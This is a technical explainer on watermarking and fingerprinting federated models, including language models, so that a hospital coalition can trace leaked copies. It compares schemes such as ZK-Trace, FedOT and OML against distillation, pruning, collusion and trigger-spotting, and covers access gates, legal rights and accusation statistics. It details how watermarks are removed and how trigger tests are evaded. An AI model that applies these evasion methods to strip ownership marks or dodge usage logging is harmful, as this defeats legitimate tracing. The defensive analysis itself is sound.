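Karim and colleagues also measured how well the public strings survived changes to the model. These strings show who contributed to the model rather than who leaked it, but they use the same scale factors as the weight carrier. The table gives the model's accuracy and the share of contributors that the test still identified.

| Change | Stations: accuracy | Identified | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Identified |
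| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.4% | 98% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Half the channels deleted | 31.2% | 98% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Scale factors rounded to 2 bits | 29.4% | 98% | 29.4% | 100% |
| Further training | 82.2% | 98% | 79.1% | 100% |
| Distillation | 80.4% | 15% | 80.6% | 15% |

The second and third rows are weak evidence that the marks survive. Each test question offers five classes, so guessing gets 20% right, and a model that gets 30% has little practical value. The result for further training is better evidence, because that model is still useful and the marks are as readable as before. Distillation also leaves a useful model, but it reduces identification almost to the 10% expected by chance.

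A member who can work out its own secret string poses another threat. Karim and colleagues tested an insider who tampered with both carriers, each in a different way. With the least effort, the insider escaped in 5 of 20 runs. With more effort it escaped in all 20, and with still more it escaped in none, because that much tampering left a recognisable trace. The insider in the tests couldn't see its score and so didn't know when to stop, but a real insider might be able to estimate it. Karim and colleagues describe this threat as unresolved.

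### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Two of the five earlier schemes, FedTracker and WAFFLE, have already appeared. FedIPR and FedZKP put ownership marks in the weights, while DUW gives each member a key that shows in the model's outputs. Karim and colleagues distilled a model from each scheme ten times on each dataset and counted how often the mark survived:

| Scheme | Location of the mark | Stations | CIFAR-10 |
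| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZK-Trace, feature carrier | Features | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ZK-Trace, weight carrier | Weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FedIPR | Weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FedZKP | Weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FedTracker | Weights | Chance level | Chance level |
| DUW | Outputs | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| WAFFLE | Outputs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The comparison favours the feature mark, because this kind of distillation trains the new network to reproduce the old one's features. The feature mark also survived 19 of 20 transfers to a network with a different architecture. But it disappeared in all 20 runs when the new network learned only from the old one's outputs, and in all 20 when a change to the network expressed its features in different coordinates but kept its answers the same.

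The firm decides how to distil version 40, and if it suspects a mark, it has no reason to copy the features. The feature carrier is therefore most useful against a firm that distils for ordinary reasons, such as speed.

DUW's perfect score on CIFAR-10 is encouraging because the mark is in the model's answers, but three successes in ten on the station data could be luck. WAFFLE's mark was already weak before distillation. DUW has no collusion-resistant code.

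Distillation also gives the firm a less accurate model. Karim and colleagues' distilled models were about 13 points less accurate than the original on the station data and 4 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, even though they were trained on the same data as the original. Member 7 has only its own scans, so its distilled model would probably be even less accurate, as Bakr and colleagues' tests suggest.

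### Who runs the comparison?

When outsiders tested earlier watermarking schemes, they found them less robust than their designers had claimed. Lukas and colleagues took eleven of these schemes, including Uchida's weight mark and Adi's triggers, and surveyed 29 methods that might remove a mark. They let defenders and attackers choose their best settings, and called a scheme robust only if some setting withstood every attack. None was robust on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, and the resulting models were still accurate.

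Some of the successful methods were ordinary ways of deriving one model from another that nobody had previously tried against watermarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly criticises research on triggers for testing too few attacks and overlooking attackers who adapt to the scheme. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to White-Box Neural Network Watermarking Robustness* found that no existing method of marking weights withstood a reordering of the network's units, although undoing the reordering made the marks readable again.

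Newer schemes have much better reported results. *ComMark* (2025) makes its triggers by compressing pictures so that they lose fine detail. On CIFAR-10, 98.1% of its triggers still worked after further training. After 90% pruning, over 95% still worked, compared with less than 50% for the older schemes tested. *DeepTracer* (2025) aims to make triggers carry over to an imitation by tying them closely to the model's normal task. Choosing the trigger classes carefully instead of at random raised the success rate on stolen models by 9.35% and lowered it on innocent ones by 4.39%.

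*SEW* (2026) still describes current black-box marks as insufficiently robust, and attributes this partly to triggers that are not specific enough. If a network also gives the agreed answer to inputs that merely resemble a trigger, an attacker doesn't need the real trigger to remove the mark. SEW trains the network to give that answer to a narrower range of inputs, and reports success against six removal attacks.

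In all three cases, the people who designed the scheme also ran the tests. The eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues examined had also passed their designers' tests, so the hospitals should treat the results for these three as promising and wait for someone else to try to break the schemes.

The same weaknesses affect language models. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), many marks that depend on particular questions and answers can weaken after further training, pruning, quantisation or merging. Changing the instructions a service gives the model can also weaken them, even though the weights stay the same.

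### How MPAI measures a mark

Common measurements would make such claims easier to compare. MPAI, a standards organisation for data coding with AI, evaluates marks for imperceptibility, robustness and the amount of computing they need. Anyone who wants to add a method must supply a detailed description, working software and the training settings.

For imperceptibility, MPAI compares a marked and an unmarked network:

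impact = |unmarked performance − marked performance| / unmarked performance × 100

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a mark that improved the network by 2% would get the same figure as one that harmed it by 2%. MPAI says that performance means accuracy for networks that classify pictures, but some of its figures for damaged networks are as high as 841, and accuracy can't fall by more than 100%. The figures make sense if they are changes in the error rate. An error rate of 9.6% that rose by 841% would reach about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

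To test robustness, MPAI applies each change at increasing strength and records the harm to the network and the state of the mark. The table shows results for ResNet8, a small network, with a weight mark of Uchida's type and a set of triggers. MPAI counts the trigger mark as present only if more than 40% of the triggers work.

| Change | Weight mark: rise in errors | Wrong bits | Triggers: rise in errors | Triggers working |
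| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten more rounds of training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate noise | 19% | 0% | 13% | 77% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 13% | 0% | 39% | 54% |
| Half the weights deleted | 73% | 0% | 161% | 30% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 345% | 0% | 249% | 12% |

The weight mark survived every change to the model. The triggers failed only after the error rate had more than doubled, when the model would have little commercial value to the firm.

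The two marks differ more in how much computing they need. Embedding the weight mark lengthened training by 16.67% on average, and the triggers lengthened it by 62.69%. Reading the weight mark takes a single calculation, whereas checking triggers means running the network on each of them.

MPAI tests noise, further training, quantisation, pruning and writing a second mark over the first, but not distillation. A weight mark could therefore get perfect scores on these tests and still disappear in the way Karim and colleagues observed.

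MPAI also tests a network that outlines objects in pictures, a task close to what some scan readers do. It changed the values of 512 secretly chosen weights, and the overlap between the predicted and true outlines changed by 8.7%. If that change was a loss, it would be hard to accept in a hospital.

### Could a mark be impossible to remove?

No mark can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. This follows from two of the requirements set out by Lukas and colleagues. Robustness means that every model derived from the marked one still has the mark, and integrity means that models trained without access to the marked one don't have it. An attacker with enough scans and computing power could take version 40, ignore it and train a new model from scratch. This formally counts as a removal attack, and by integrity the new model has no mark. Any realistic guarantee must therefore assume that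 the attacker's resources are limited. That assumption is fairly reasonable here because each hospital has so few scans.

A similar argument shows why output-only distillation is so damaging. Suppose members 7 and 4 have copies with different marks in the weights but the same answers to every scan. Anyone who trains a new network only on those answers gets the same training data from either copy, so no test of the new network can show which copy it came from. A recipient watermark can survive this kind of copying only if it changes the answers to some of the inputs that the imitator uses. The same is true if the imitator has the weights but doesn't use them.

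Guarantees are possible for smaller changes. Karim and colleagues prove that if a row of the key has length 1, the row's bit can't flip unless the weights move by at least the size of the row's sum. If the sum is 0.8, any change with a total length below 0.8 leaves the bit unchanged. This holds even if the person making the change has the weights and knows the key.

Another approach is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) brings to watermarks. In general, this technique runs a test on many randomly disturbed versions of something and uses the average result, which can't change abruptly. Suppose a mark is readable in 99% of versions after someone adds noise with a standard deviation of s to every weight. Whatever change an attacker then makes, the mark stays readable in at least the following share of disturbed versions:

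| Total length of the change | Guaranteed share |
| --- | --- |
| s | 91% |
| 2s | 63% |
| 3s | 25% |

The limit is strict for large networks. With a million weights, the noise has a total length of about 1,000 times s, so the network evidently tolerates random changes hundreds of times longer than the guarantee covers. Further training could easily exceed the limit. The guarantee would then no longer apply, though the mark might well survive.

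Neither guarantee covers a distilled model, whose weights are new. For the feature carrier, Karim and colleagues prove a separate limit on the share of bits that distillation can make wrong:

share of wrong bits ≤ share of weak probes + (typical feature error / margin)²

The margin is how far from zero a probe's sum should be. A probe is weak if its sum falls short of the margin or it already gives the wrong bit. If 2% of the probes are weak and the typical error is 0.3 of the margin, at most 2% + 9% = 11% of the bits will be wrong. An imitator who copies only the outputs has no reason to keep the feature error small, so in that case the formula gives no useful limit on the number of wrong bits.

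### Accuracy, length and survival

A longer mark can survive more errors, but the length needed rises steeply. For planning, Karim and colleagues take the length that the π²/2 formula gives for a Tardos code with two labels and divide it by (1 − 2q)². Here q is the share of bits that come out wrong after the colluders have chosen their string. With ten members and a false accusation rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives these lengths:

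| Wrong bits | 2 colluders | 3 colluders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 182 | 410 |
| 5% | 225 | 506 |
| 15% | 372 | 835 |
| 25% | 728 | 1,637 |
| 40% | 4,546 | 10,227 |

A mark with half its bits wrong can't be told apart from random bits, so making it longer doesn't help. Distillation had this effect on the weight marks. The feature carrier's average error rate stayed well below 50% after feature-matching distillation, at 19.5% of bits on the station data and 11.9% on CIFAR-10. In the one transfer that failed, 49.8% of the bits were wrong.

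Karim and colleagues also calculated firmer guarantees for particular error rates. With 512 bits, two colluders and 4% of bits wrong, the miss rate is at most 0.96%. But when they averaged pairs of copies, 11% to 14% of the bits on which both copies agreed came out wrong, so this guarantee doesn't apply to their own networks. The test still missed only 8 of the 720 pairs.

A longer mark can reduce accuracy, especially in a small network. When MPAI marked ResNet8 near the end of training, the error rate changed by 2% with 512 weights, 30% with 4,096 and 175% with 16,144. In the much larger VGG16, marking 16,144 weights at the same stage changed the error rate by only 1%. Marking 16,144 of ResNet8's weights at the start of training also changed it by only 1%, but marks added that early faded as training continued. The correlation between a 512-weight mark and its original values was about 0.71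 when MPAI added the mark at the start and 0.999 when it did so near the end.

ZK-Trace's recipient watermarks substantially lower accuracy. The weight carrier lowers it by about 4.5 percentage points, and the feature carrier by 4.8 points on the station data and 6.1 on CIFAR-10. The coordinator's own model is unaffected, but the members have to work with the marked copies. The loss also varies widely between classes. In a separate test on the station data, the share of cases that the marked copies recognised fell by 0.9 points for one type of interference and by 18 for another, with the largest losses on the types that were already hard to recognise. A similar pattern in a scan reader could cause it to miss more of the findings that doctors most need help with.

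Other marks reduce performance less but offer different protection. FedTracker's marks reduce it by less than one point, but its designers didn't consider collusion. For language models, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports losses of up to about two points on three standard tests when a model learns to watermark its text. This watermark helps to recognise the model but not to tell members' copies apart.

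How much accuracy a hospital can give up depends on how much it gained by joining. If the shared model is four points more accurate than the one member 3 could have trained alone, a mark that lowers accuracy by five points leaves member 3 worse off than if it had stayed out. A hospital with few scans probably gained much more and could accept the same mark.

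## How can the use of a model be traced, and not only its copies?

A watermark that survives everything the firm does to version 40 is useful only once the hospitals suspect the firm and test its product, and they may have no reason to suspect it. The firm sells readings through an online service that hides the weights. Member 7 could also run version 40 on its own machines for paying private clinics, where outsiders would see almost nothing. The hospitals can look for such use or try to ensure that nobody can run the model without leaving a log entry.

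### Searching for the model

The easiest place to search is a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model's weights. The hospitals can download every model whose layers have the same shapes as version 40's and run a white-box check on each. Because they may check many models, they need a strict threshold. At the z-score of 4 that Bakr and colleagues use for their shared mark, a search of 100,000 unrelated models would produce about three false matches. At a threshold of 6, about one unrelated model in a billion would match. But a firm that charges for readings has no reason to publish the weights, so this search will mostly find careless leaks and people who give the model away.

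To test a service, the hospitals have to buy readings and hide triggers among ordinary scans. In the earlier example, an unrelated model matched each of the 20 triggers 10% of the time, and the firm's model matched each 60% of the time. The hospitals could send three triggers first and send the other 17 only if at least one matches. This would clear 73% of unrelated products after three triggers but miss 6% of leaked copies. Screening a thousand unrelated products would take about 7,600 trigger queries instead of 20,000.

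The firm may try to spot these queries. ETSI describes a detector that inspects every query and returns a random answer to any that looks like an ownership test. With ten possible findings, random answers match a tenth of the triggers, which is what the hospitals would expect from an unrelated model.

Triggers that are harder to spot can also reduce a model's accuracy more. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, compared two kinds of trigger in Mistral-7B, a language model. Random strings of tokens had little effect on the model's performance on other tasks, but a service could easily reject them. Triggers written in natural language are harder to reject, but learning them made the model noticeably less accurate. Averaging the model's weights with the original model's during training recovered most of the lost accuracy for up to 1,024 triggers.

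Services can also disable triggers by accident, because many add their own instructions to whatever the user types. In the same tests, only 61.9% of the triggers still worked with such instructions in the basic Mistral model, and 47.1% in a version trained to follow instructions. When the training included 20 sample instructions, over 98% of the triggers worked in both models, even with instructions the models had not seen. The basic model's average score on other tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.46, while the other model's stayed at 0.60. A scan-reading service might resize or sharpen each scan first, so the hospitals should train their triggers with those changes too.

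Planting eight times as many triggers left fewer than twice as many working after further training on 50,000 ordinary instructions. Of 1,024 triggers, 712 still worked, compared with 1,171 of 8,192. The hospitals also use up triggers with each accusation.

None of these methods detects use that stays inside an organisation. A drug company could apply a shared model to a project that the agreement excludes without offering a service that anyone could query or ever publishing a prediction. Its partners would probably learn of it only from an employee.

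### Images that carry both marks

If the mark is in the model's outputs, the tester can check a sample of them without querying the service. FedOT, the scheme by Cheng and colleagues that puts a shared mark and a member's mark into one string, marks the outputs of image generators. It wouldn't work for the scan reader, but the hospitals could use it if they also trained a model to produce artificial scans for teaching.

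FedOT uses Stable Diffusion, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a small array of numbers, a network called a U-Net learns to create new arrays from noise, and a decoder turns each array into a picture. The members train only the U-Net. Before they start, the coordinator trains a separate decoder for each member, so that every picture the decoder produces contains that member's 48-bit string. The first 16 bits are the same for everyone, and the other 32 identify the member. Another network reads the string from the finished picture.

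Marking a decoder takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. The members never change the decoder, so the mark is there from the first round. BlackCATT's triggers, by contrast, took hundreds of rounds to become reliable against collusion.

Cheng and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of five members' models. The test attributed 98.12% of them to the right member and 1.88% to a wrong one. If errors on different images are independent, a majority vote over three images would cut the error rate to about 0.1%.

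The ownership test that comes first is less convincing. It requires at least 69% of the shared bits to match, and Cheng and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.1% at that threshold. That rate is hard to reconcile with a test of 16 bits, because at least 12 would have to match, and random bits do so 3.8% of the time. The hospitals should therefore test several images before trying to identify which member was responsible.

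Editing a picture damages the mark but doesn't usually destroy it. In the variant that Cheng and colleagues recommend, 90% of the bits were still correct after cropping, 80% after heavy JPEG compression and 78% after halving the resolution. Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

A member could also replace the marked decoder with the original, which anyone can download. In an unprotected model, this erased the mark and barely affected the pictures. FedOT defends against this by retraining the encoder and decoder before the members start, so that the arrays represent photographic negatives. The U-Net learns to create such arrays, and the original decoder turns them into pictures with inverted brightness.

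Cheng and colleagues measured the damage with FID, a score for how much generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. Replacing the decoder raised FID from 20.4 to 40.5. An attacker who noticed the inversion and reversed it lowered FID to 25.1, but would still have done better with the free public model that the members started from, which scored 23.0.

On a second dataset, however, the protected model scored 27.7 before any attack, while the free public model scored 22.1 (lower is better). By this measure, even honest members would have been better off with the public model.

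Collusion remains a problem. When two members averaged their decoders, 95% of the shared bits were correct, but only 68% to 69% of each colluder's own bits were, or about 22 of 32. An innocent hospital with a random string would match 16 bits on average, but among eight such hospitals, there is an 18% chance that at least one matches 22 or more in a given image. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a strong shared mark with a weak member's mark could indicate collusion, but they leave this for later work.

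### Marks in written text

Suppose the hospitals also train a language model to draft the written report on each scan. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A common way to mark the text is to use a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and to make the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers won't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If g of n tokens are green, the z-score is

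z = (g − n/2) / (√n/2)

About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green. If 240 of 400 tokens are green, the z-score is (240 − 200)/10 = 4, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

Usually, the program that runs the model makes the green tokens more likely, so a firm with the weights can leave that step out. To prevent this, the coordinator can generate a lot of marked text and train the model on it until the model produces more green tokens without that step. The bias is then in the weights, so the firm's reports will contain the mark whatever program it uses.

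Further training on unmarked text can weaken the preference. The tester can compensate by collecting more text, but the amount needed rises quickly:

| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed for an average z-score of 4 |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 52% | 10,000 |
| 51% | 40,000 |

Medical reports probably need more than this because they contain many stock phrases. If "no evidence of fracture" appears in 300 reports, it is still only one piece of evidence, so the tester should count each repeated phrase once.

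Unlike a mark in the weights, a mark in the text can pass to a new model trained on that text. If the firm trains a model on reports written by the hospitals' model, the new model may pick up some of the preference for green tokens. ETSI describes the same principle for images, under the name "radioactive data". The owner of a dataset adds a nearly invisible mark to some of the images, and a network trained on the dataset shows traces of it. Marking 2% of the images is enough for a significant trace, and accuracy should suffer little if the share stays below 10%.

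The trace in a text model would be faint if the firm mixed the marked reports with other text. As a rough guide, if a tenth of the training text is marked and the new model picks up a tenth of the original preference for green tokens, their share of its output would be 51% instead of 60%. The hospitals would then need 40,000 tokens, or a few hundred short reports, to detect it. The firm could also remove much of the mark by having another model reword the reports before training on them.

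Even a clear trace would show only that the new model learned from the hospitals' reports. The firm might have obtained those reports lawfully, for example from a clinic that published them, and never had version 40.

### Answers with no room for a mark

A diagnosis has far less room for a mark than a picture or a page of text. If the model picks one of ten findings, its answer contains at most 3.3 bits of information, and the doctor needs all of them. The only way to mark the answers is therefore to change some of them.

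ETSI describes a scheme for catching imitators in which a service deliberately gives the wrong label to a small share of queries, for example under 0.5%. Anyone who trains a model on the service's answers also trains it on these mistakes, and the owner can later use the same queries as triggers to identify that model. At 0.5%, a hospital that read 10,000 scans a year with the service would get 50 deliberately wrong diagnoses, which no hospital could accept.

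Some models that read scans give more than a label. If a model reports an 87.3142% probability of a fracture, the last two digits could contain part of a mark without affecting any decision, but the firm could round them off. The outline of an organ has room for more of the mark, since moving a few pixels at the edge rarely matters to a doctor. However, the firm could smooth the edge, and a surgeon or radiotherapist may need it to be exact. If the model gives only a diagnosis, the hospitals have to rely on triggers or control access to the model.

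### A shared server

If every prediction has to pass through a gate, the coalition can log it there. This works only if nobody has a usable copy of the model outside the gate. In ordinary federated learning, every member has one because members train the weights on their own machines. The coalition therefore has to put training behind the gate as well, or accept that members can leak the versions they trained.

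The simplest gate is a shared server. Hospital 3 uploads a scan. The server runs the model, records the member, the time and a hash of the scan, and sends back the outline. This takes little longer than running the model locally, but whoever operates the server sees the scan. The hospitals formed a coalition because they couldn't share scans freely, so a shared server could defeat the coalition's purpose. If the server fails, none of the ten hospitals can use the model.

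Member 7 could still upload the private clinics' scans as its own. The log would show that member 7's requests had risen from, say, 200 a day to 900, but not whose patients the scans came from.

Member 7 could also use the answers to train an imitation. ETSI suggests limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious patterns. Cheng, Contente and colleagues prove a result that supports limits. Under certain assumptions, the following number of answers is enough to imitate a model:

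N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the type of model, ε is the error the imitator will accept, δ is the probability of failure and C is a constant. Under this formula, an imitator needs four times as many answers to halve the error. The hospitals can't calculate a quota from it, because the constant and the complexity of a real network are hard to determine.

### An encrypted model

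TCLearn-C controls use of the model by controlling who can decrypt its results. The supervisor sends hospital 3 the encrypted version 40 with a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. Hospital 3 runs the model on an encrypted scan and returns the encrypted outline to the supervisor, who has the private key. Lugan and colleagues require the supervisor to check that what the hospital sent really is a result before returning it in readable form.

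The supervisor sees the outline but not the scan, and can log the member, the time and the result. The supervisor's check is essential, because without it a member could send in encrypted weights instead of an outline and get them back decrypted.

The check may not catch everything. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on the encrypted numbers, so member 7 could in principle encode part of a weight by shifting the edge of an outline by a pixel in places. At 100 bits per outline, a million 32-bit weights would take 320,000 outlines. A limit on requests would make this very slow.

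The computing required is a much more serious problem. Cheng, Contente and colleagues put it at 1,000 to 100,000 times that of an ordinary calculation. A scan that normally takes a tenth of a second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours. Better methods and faster chips may have narrowed this range since 2024, but a hospital should time its own model before committing.

Accuracy can suffer too. Most of these encryption schemes can only add and multiply, while neural networks also use other functions. One of these is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Lugan and colleagues mention replacing it with a Taylor series, which uses only additions and multiplications:

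1/(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48

For x = 1 this gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731, but for x = 4 it gives 0.17 instead of 0.98. The numbers in the network therefore have to stay small, or the series has to be longer, which takes even more computing. Lugan and colleagues also point to a faster scheme called TFHE, which Bourse and others had used for a simplified network that reads handwritten digits. That task is much easier than outlining a bladder in a three-dimensional scan.

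Every result goes through the supervisor, so no hospital could read a scan at night if the supervisor's server was down. An intruder who stole the private key could also decrypt every copy of the model.

### A sealed machine in each hospital

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't look into. It could give the hospitals most of the secrecy of encryption with far less computation. The coordinator sends hospital 3 an encrypted copy of version 40. The protected area then uses a signed hash to prove that it is running the approved program, and receives the key to the weights. When a scan comes in, the program checks that the hospital has permission, runs the model and releases only the outline.

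Nobody outside the hospital needs to see the scan or the result. The program could count scans and report the count once a week, so the hospital could keep working if its connection failed. However, the coordinator would know only what the program reported. To tell member 7's own patients from the private clinics' patients, the coordinator would also need something like scans signed by each hospital's scanners.

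Sealed machines can also solve the training problem. Lugan and colleagues suggest "tamper-proof black boxes" that would decrypt the model, train it on the hospital's scans and encrypt it again. Member 7 could then help to train version 40 without having a readable copy. All the members would have to let an outside company install and maintain the boxes.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues rate the slowdown as moderate but give no figure. They considered the technology ready for ordinary processors but not yet for the graphics processors that large models need. Cloud companies were already working with NVIDIA to offer protected versions of its H100 chip, though, and their assessment is probably out of date. In any case, a scan reader might be small enough to run on an ordinary processor if the hospitals could accept slower readings.

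The hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that trust might be misplaced. ETSI warns of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as timing or memory traffic. Member 7 would have the machine in its own building and unlimited time to attack it. One successful attack would give it a permanent copy, and a flaw in the chip would affect all ten hospitals.

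### A signed permission for every scan

OML ("open-access, monetizable, loyal") is meant to let anyone download a model and run it locally, but only with the owner's permission for each use. In the ideal version, hospital 3 computes a hash of the scan and sends it to the coordinator. The coordinator logs the request and returns a permission, which is a digital signature on that hash. The hospital then runs the model on the scan and the permission. The model produces the normal outline if the permission is valid and a useless one otherwise. The coordinator never sees the scan, and a permission for one scan won't work for another.

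The difficulty is in making the model insist on the permission. A program that checks the signature before running the model would be easy to write, but member 7 has the file and could delete the check. Cheng, Contente and colleagues therefore want the check to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as training a new model. They consider several ways to do this:

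- Obfuscation scrambles the program so that the check is hard to find. It costs almost nothing in speed, but a determined expert will eventually get through.
- Protected hardware and homomorphic encryption are much more secure, with the drawbacks already described.
- A hybrid protects a small, essential part of the model with hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest.

A very strong theoretical form of obfuscation would provably be enough, but it is far too slow for real models. No design can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, since the answers alone would eventually reveal what the model does.

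OML 1.0, the implemented version, is designed to detect unauthorised use afterwards rather than block it. Members agree to request permission for every query, but the model also runs without it. Testers posing as customers send triggers to the members' services. If a service gives the agreed answer to a trigger and the log contains no permission for that query, the member has broken the rules and loses a deposit. An honest member can point to its permission in the log.

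Suppose that member 7 requests permission for a randomly chosen share a of its scans, and that testers send it n working triggers. It escapes detection only if it requests permission for every trigger, which has probability aⁿ. (The paper's appendix gives 1 − aⁿ, but its numbers fit aⁿ.) If member 7 requests no permission for a tenth of its scans, it escapes detection in 12% of tests with 20 triggers and in about one in 38,000 tests with 100 triggers. With 1,024 triggers, a member that hid only 1.4% of its scans would escape in fewer than one in a million tests.

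In practice, member 7 would log its own patients' scans and hide the private clinics', rather than choose at random. A tester posing as a patient would never catch it, but one posing as a private clinic would need very few triggers to do so. The hospitals should therefore consider who would buy unauthorised readings and have their testers pose as those buyers.

Two members could also avoid detection by running every scan through both of their copies and answering only when the two agree. This doubles the computation but defeats triggers that have a different answer in each copy. Triggers with the same answer in every copy would still work, but they wouldn't show which members were involved.

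The weakness of OML 1.0 is also an advantage for a hospital, because if the permission server fails during an emergency, a doctor can still read the scan and the hospital can report it later. In the version that Cheng, Contente and colleagues describe in detail, the member sends the full query to the server, so the hospitals would have to change that version to send only a hash.

The four gates compare as follows:

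| Gate | Who sees the scan | What the coalition can log | Slowdown | Single point of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared server | The hospital and the server's operator | Member, time, scan | Small | The server |
| Encrypted model | Only the hospital, but the supervisor sees the result | Member, time, result | 1,000 to 100,000 times | The supervisor and its key |
| Sealed machines | Only the hospital | Whatever the sealed program reports | Moderate | The chip's design |
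| OML 1.0 with hashes | Only the hospital | Member, time, hash of each scan reported | Small | The permission server, for logging only |

Sealed machines look like the best choice for the ten hospitals if they can afford them, because no other gate covers training at a reasonable speed. OML 1.0 would be cheaper and easier to introduce, but member 7 would still have a copy it could sell.

### Which legal rights cover the model?

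A gate can also strengthen the hospitals' legal position. ETSI compares four rights that might protect a machine-learning system:

| Right | Trained model | Training data | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, as part of a trained system for a real-world task |
| Copyright | Unlikely, unless it involved creative choices | No, unless the labels or selection are creative | Yes, but not what the software does |
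| Database right | Unlikely | Yes, if owner and infringer are in the EU | No |
| Trade secret | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ETSI stresses that there have been few court cases and that the law differs between countries. The design of a model's watermark is one of the creative choices that might support copyright in the model, but relying on this would be risky.

Trade secrecy is the only one of the four that clearly covers the weights, and it requires owners to show that they took adequate security measures. Ten hospitals that each kept version 40 as an ordinary file might struggle to show this. Sealed machines or an encrypted model, with a log of every use, would be much better evidence.

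Trade secrecy also has gaps. It doesn't protect public information, so a TCLearn-A coalition, which publishes its model, couldn't rely on it. Someone who buys a product legitimately and works out the secret from it isn't bound by the owner's confidentiality agreements. ETSI considers it unclear whether training an imitation on a model's answers breaches copyright or database rights. The hospitals can forbid such training in their own agreement, which would bind member 7 but not a stranger who bought readings from that member.

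## Can a coalition prove an accusation to an outsider?

Suppose the hospitals have obtained the firm's weights and recovered a recipient watermark that matches member 7's. Member 7 denies having sold anything. To convince a judge or an arbitrator, the other hospitals have to establish three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still explain it innocently |
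| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin: the firm's model comes from the coalition's model | Ownership watermark or fingerprint | A chance match, or triggers that match every model |
| Receipt: the firm has the copy that the coordinator issued to member 7 | Recipient watermark and a record of who got which mark | A chance match, or a false record |
| Leak: member 7 passed that copy on | Messages, payments, witnesses | A thief took the copy, or the coordinator leaked it |

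A recipient watermark can't show who leaked a copy, because the mark is the same whoever passed the copy on. Suppose the hospitals are 99% sure that the firm has member 7's copy, but think there is a 25% chance that a thief or the coordinator supplied it. They should then be about 74% sure that member 7 leaked it. A perfect watermark would raise this only to 75%, so they would do better to look for emails and bank transfers.

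### What is a match worth?

Suppose the test wrongly matches any given innocent member one time in 1,000. The hospitals compare the firm's model with every member's mark, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If a coalition has 20 members and none of them supplied the firm, the probability of at least one false accusation is

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 0.0198

or about 2 in 100. To keep the rate for the whole investigation at 1 in 1,000, the coalition would have to allow each member's comparison a rate of only 1 in 20,000. An outsider should therefore ask which of the two rates an accuser is quoting. (ZK-Trace's limit of one in a thousand covers the whole investigation.)

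Neither rate is the probability that the accused member is innocent, which also depends on what the hospitals knew before the test. Let p be the probability they gave, beforehand, to the firm having member 7's copy. If the test recognises the right copy 95% of the time, a match changes p to

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.001(1 − p))

The same match can then mean very different things:

| What the hospitals knew beforehand | p before the match | p after the match |
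| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is theirs, and any of the ten could be the source | 10% | 99.1% |
| The download log lists only members 7 and 4 for this version | 50% | 99.9% |
| The log shows that member 7 almost certainly never downloaded it | 0.1% | 49% |
| The product is one of 1,000 on sale, and one of them contains a leaked copy | 0.01% | 9% |

In the last row, the test would wrongly name a hospital for about ten of the unrelated products and name the right hospital for the leaked copy. The hospitals should therefore establish the model's origin before they look for a recipient.

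The log can also count in member 7's favour, as the third row shows. But the log and the mark are not fully independent, because the coordinator usually keeps both. A coordinator that wanted to blame member 7 could also invent a download in the log.

### Keys made after the fact

The firm can respond with an ownership claim of its own. With a weight mark like Uchida's, anyone who has the weights can draw a new secret matrix, extract 256 bits with it and claim those bits are the embedded message. All 256 bits will match, although nobody embedded them. ETSI points out that, with triggers, an attacker can search for inputs on which the model behaves oddly and present those as a watermark.

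The coordinator can fix this by committing to the key before sharing the model. It hashes the key together with a long random number and puts the hash in the ledger. The random number prevents members from guessing keys and checking them against the hash. In a dispute, the coordinator reveals the key and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. The firm worked out its key from version 40's weights, so it can't have a commitment from before version 40 existed.

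The commitment should also cover the list of members and their marks, the test, and the threshold. Otherwise, the coordinator could change them after seeing the firm's model. Merkle-Sign, one of the schemes in the survey *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023), does part of this. Its server puts two keys into each copy, one for itself and one for the recipient, then records the keys and the time in a Merkle tree, which condenses many hashes into one.

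An outsider may doubt the date because the hospitals run the ledger themselves. Member 7 can hardly dispute a ledger that it helped to keep, but the firm could allege that the hospitals backdated an entry together. The hospitals can answer this objection by also posting the hash in a public place that they don't control.

A dated commitment proves that the key existed by that date and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that whoever made the commitment trained the model, or that the key matches only that model.

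### Triggers that match everyone's model

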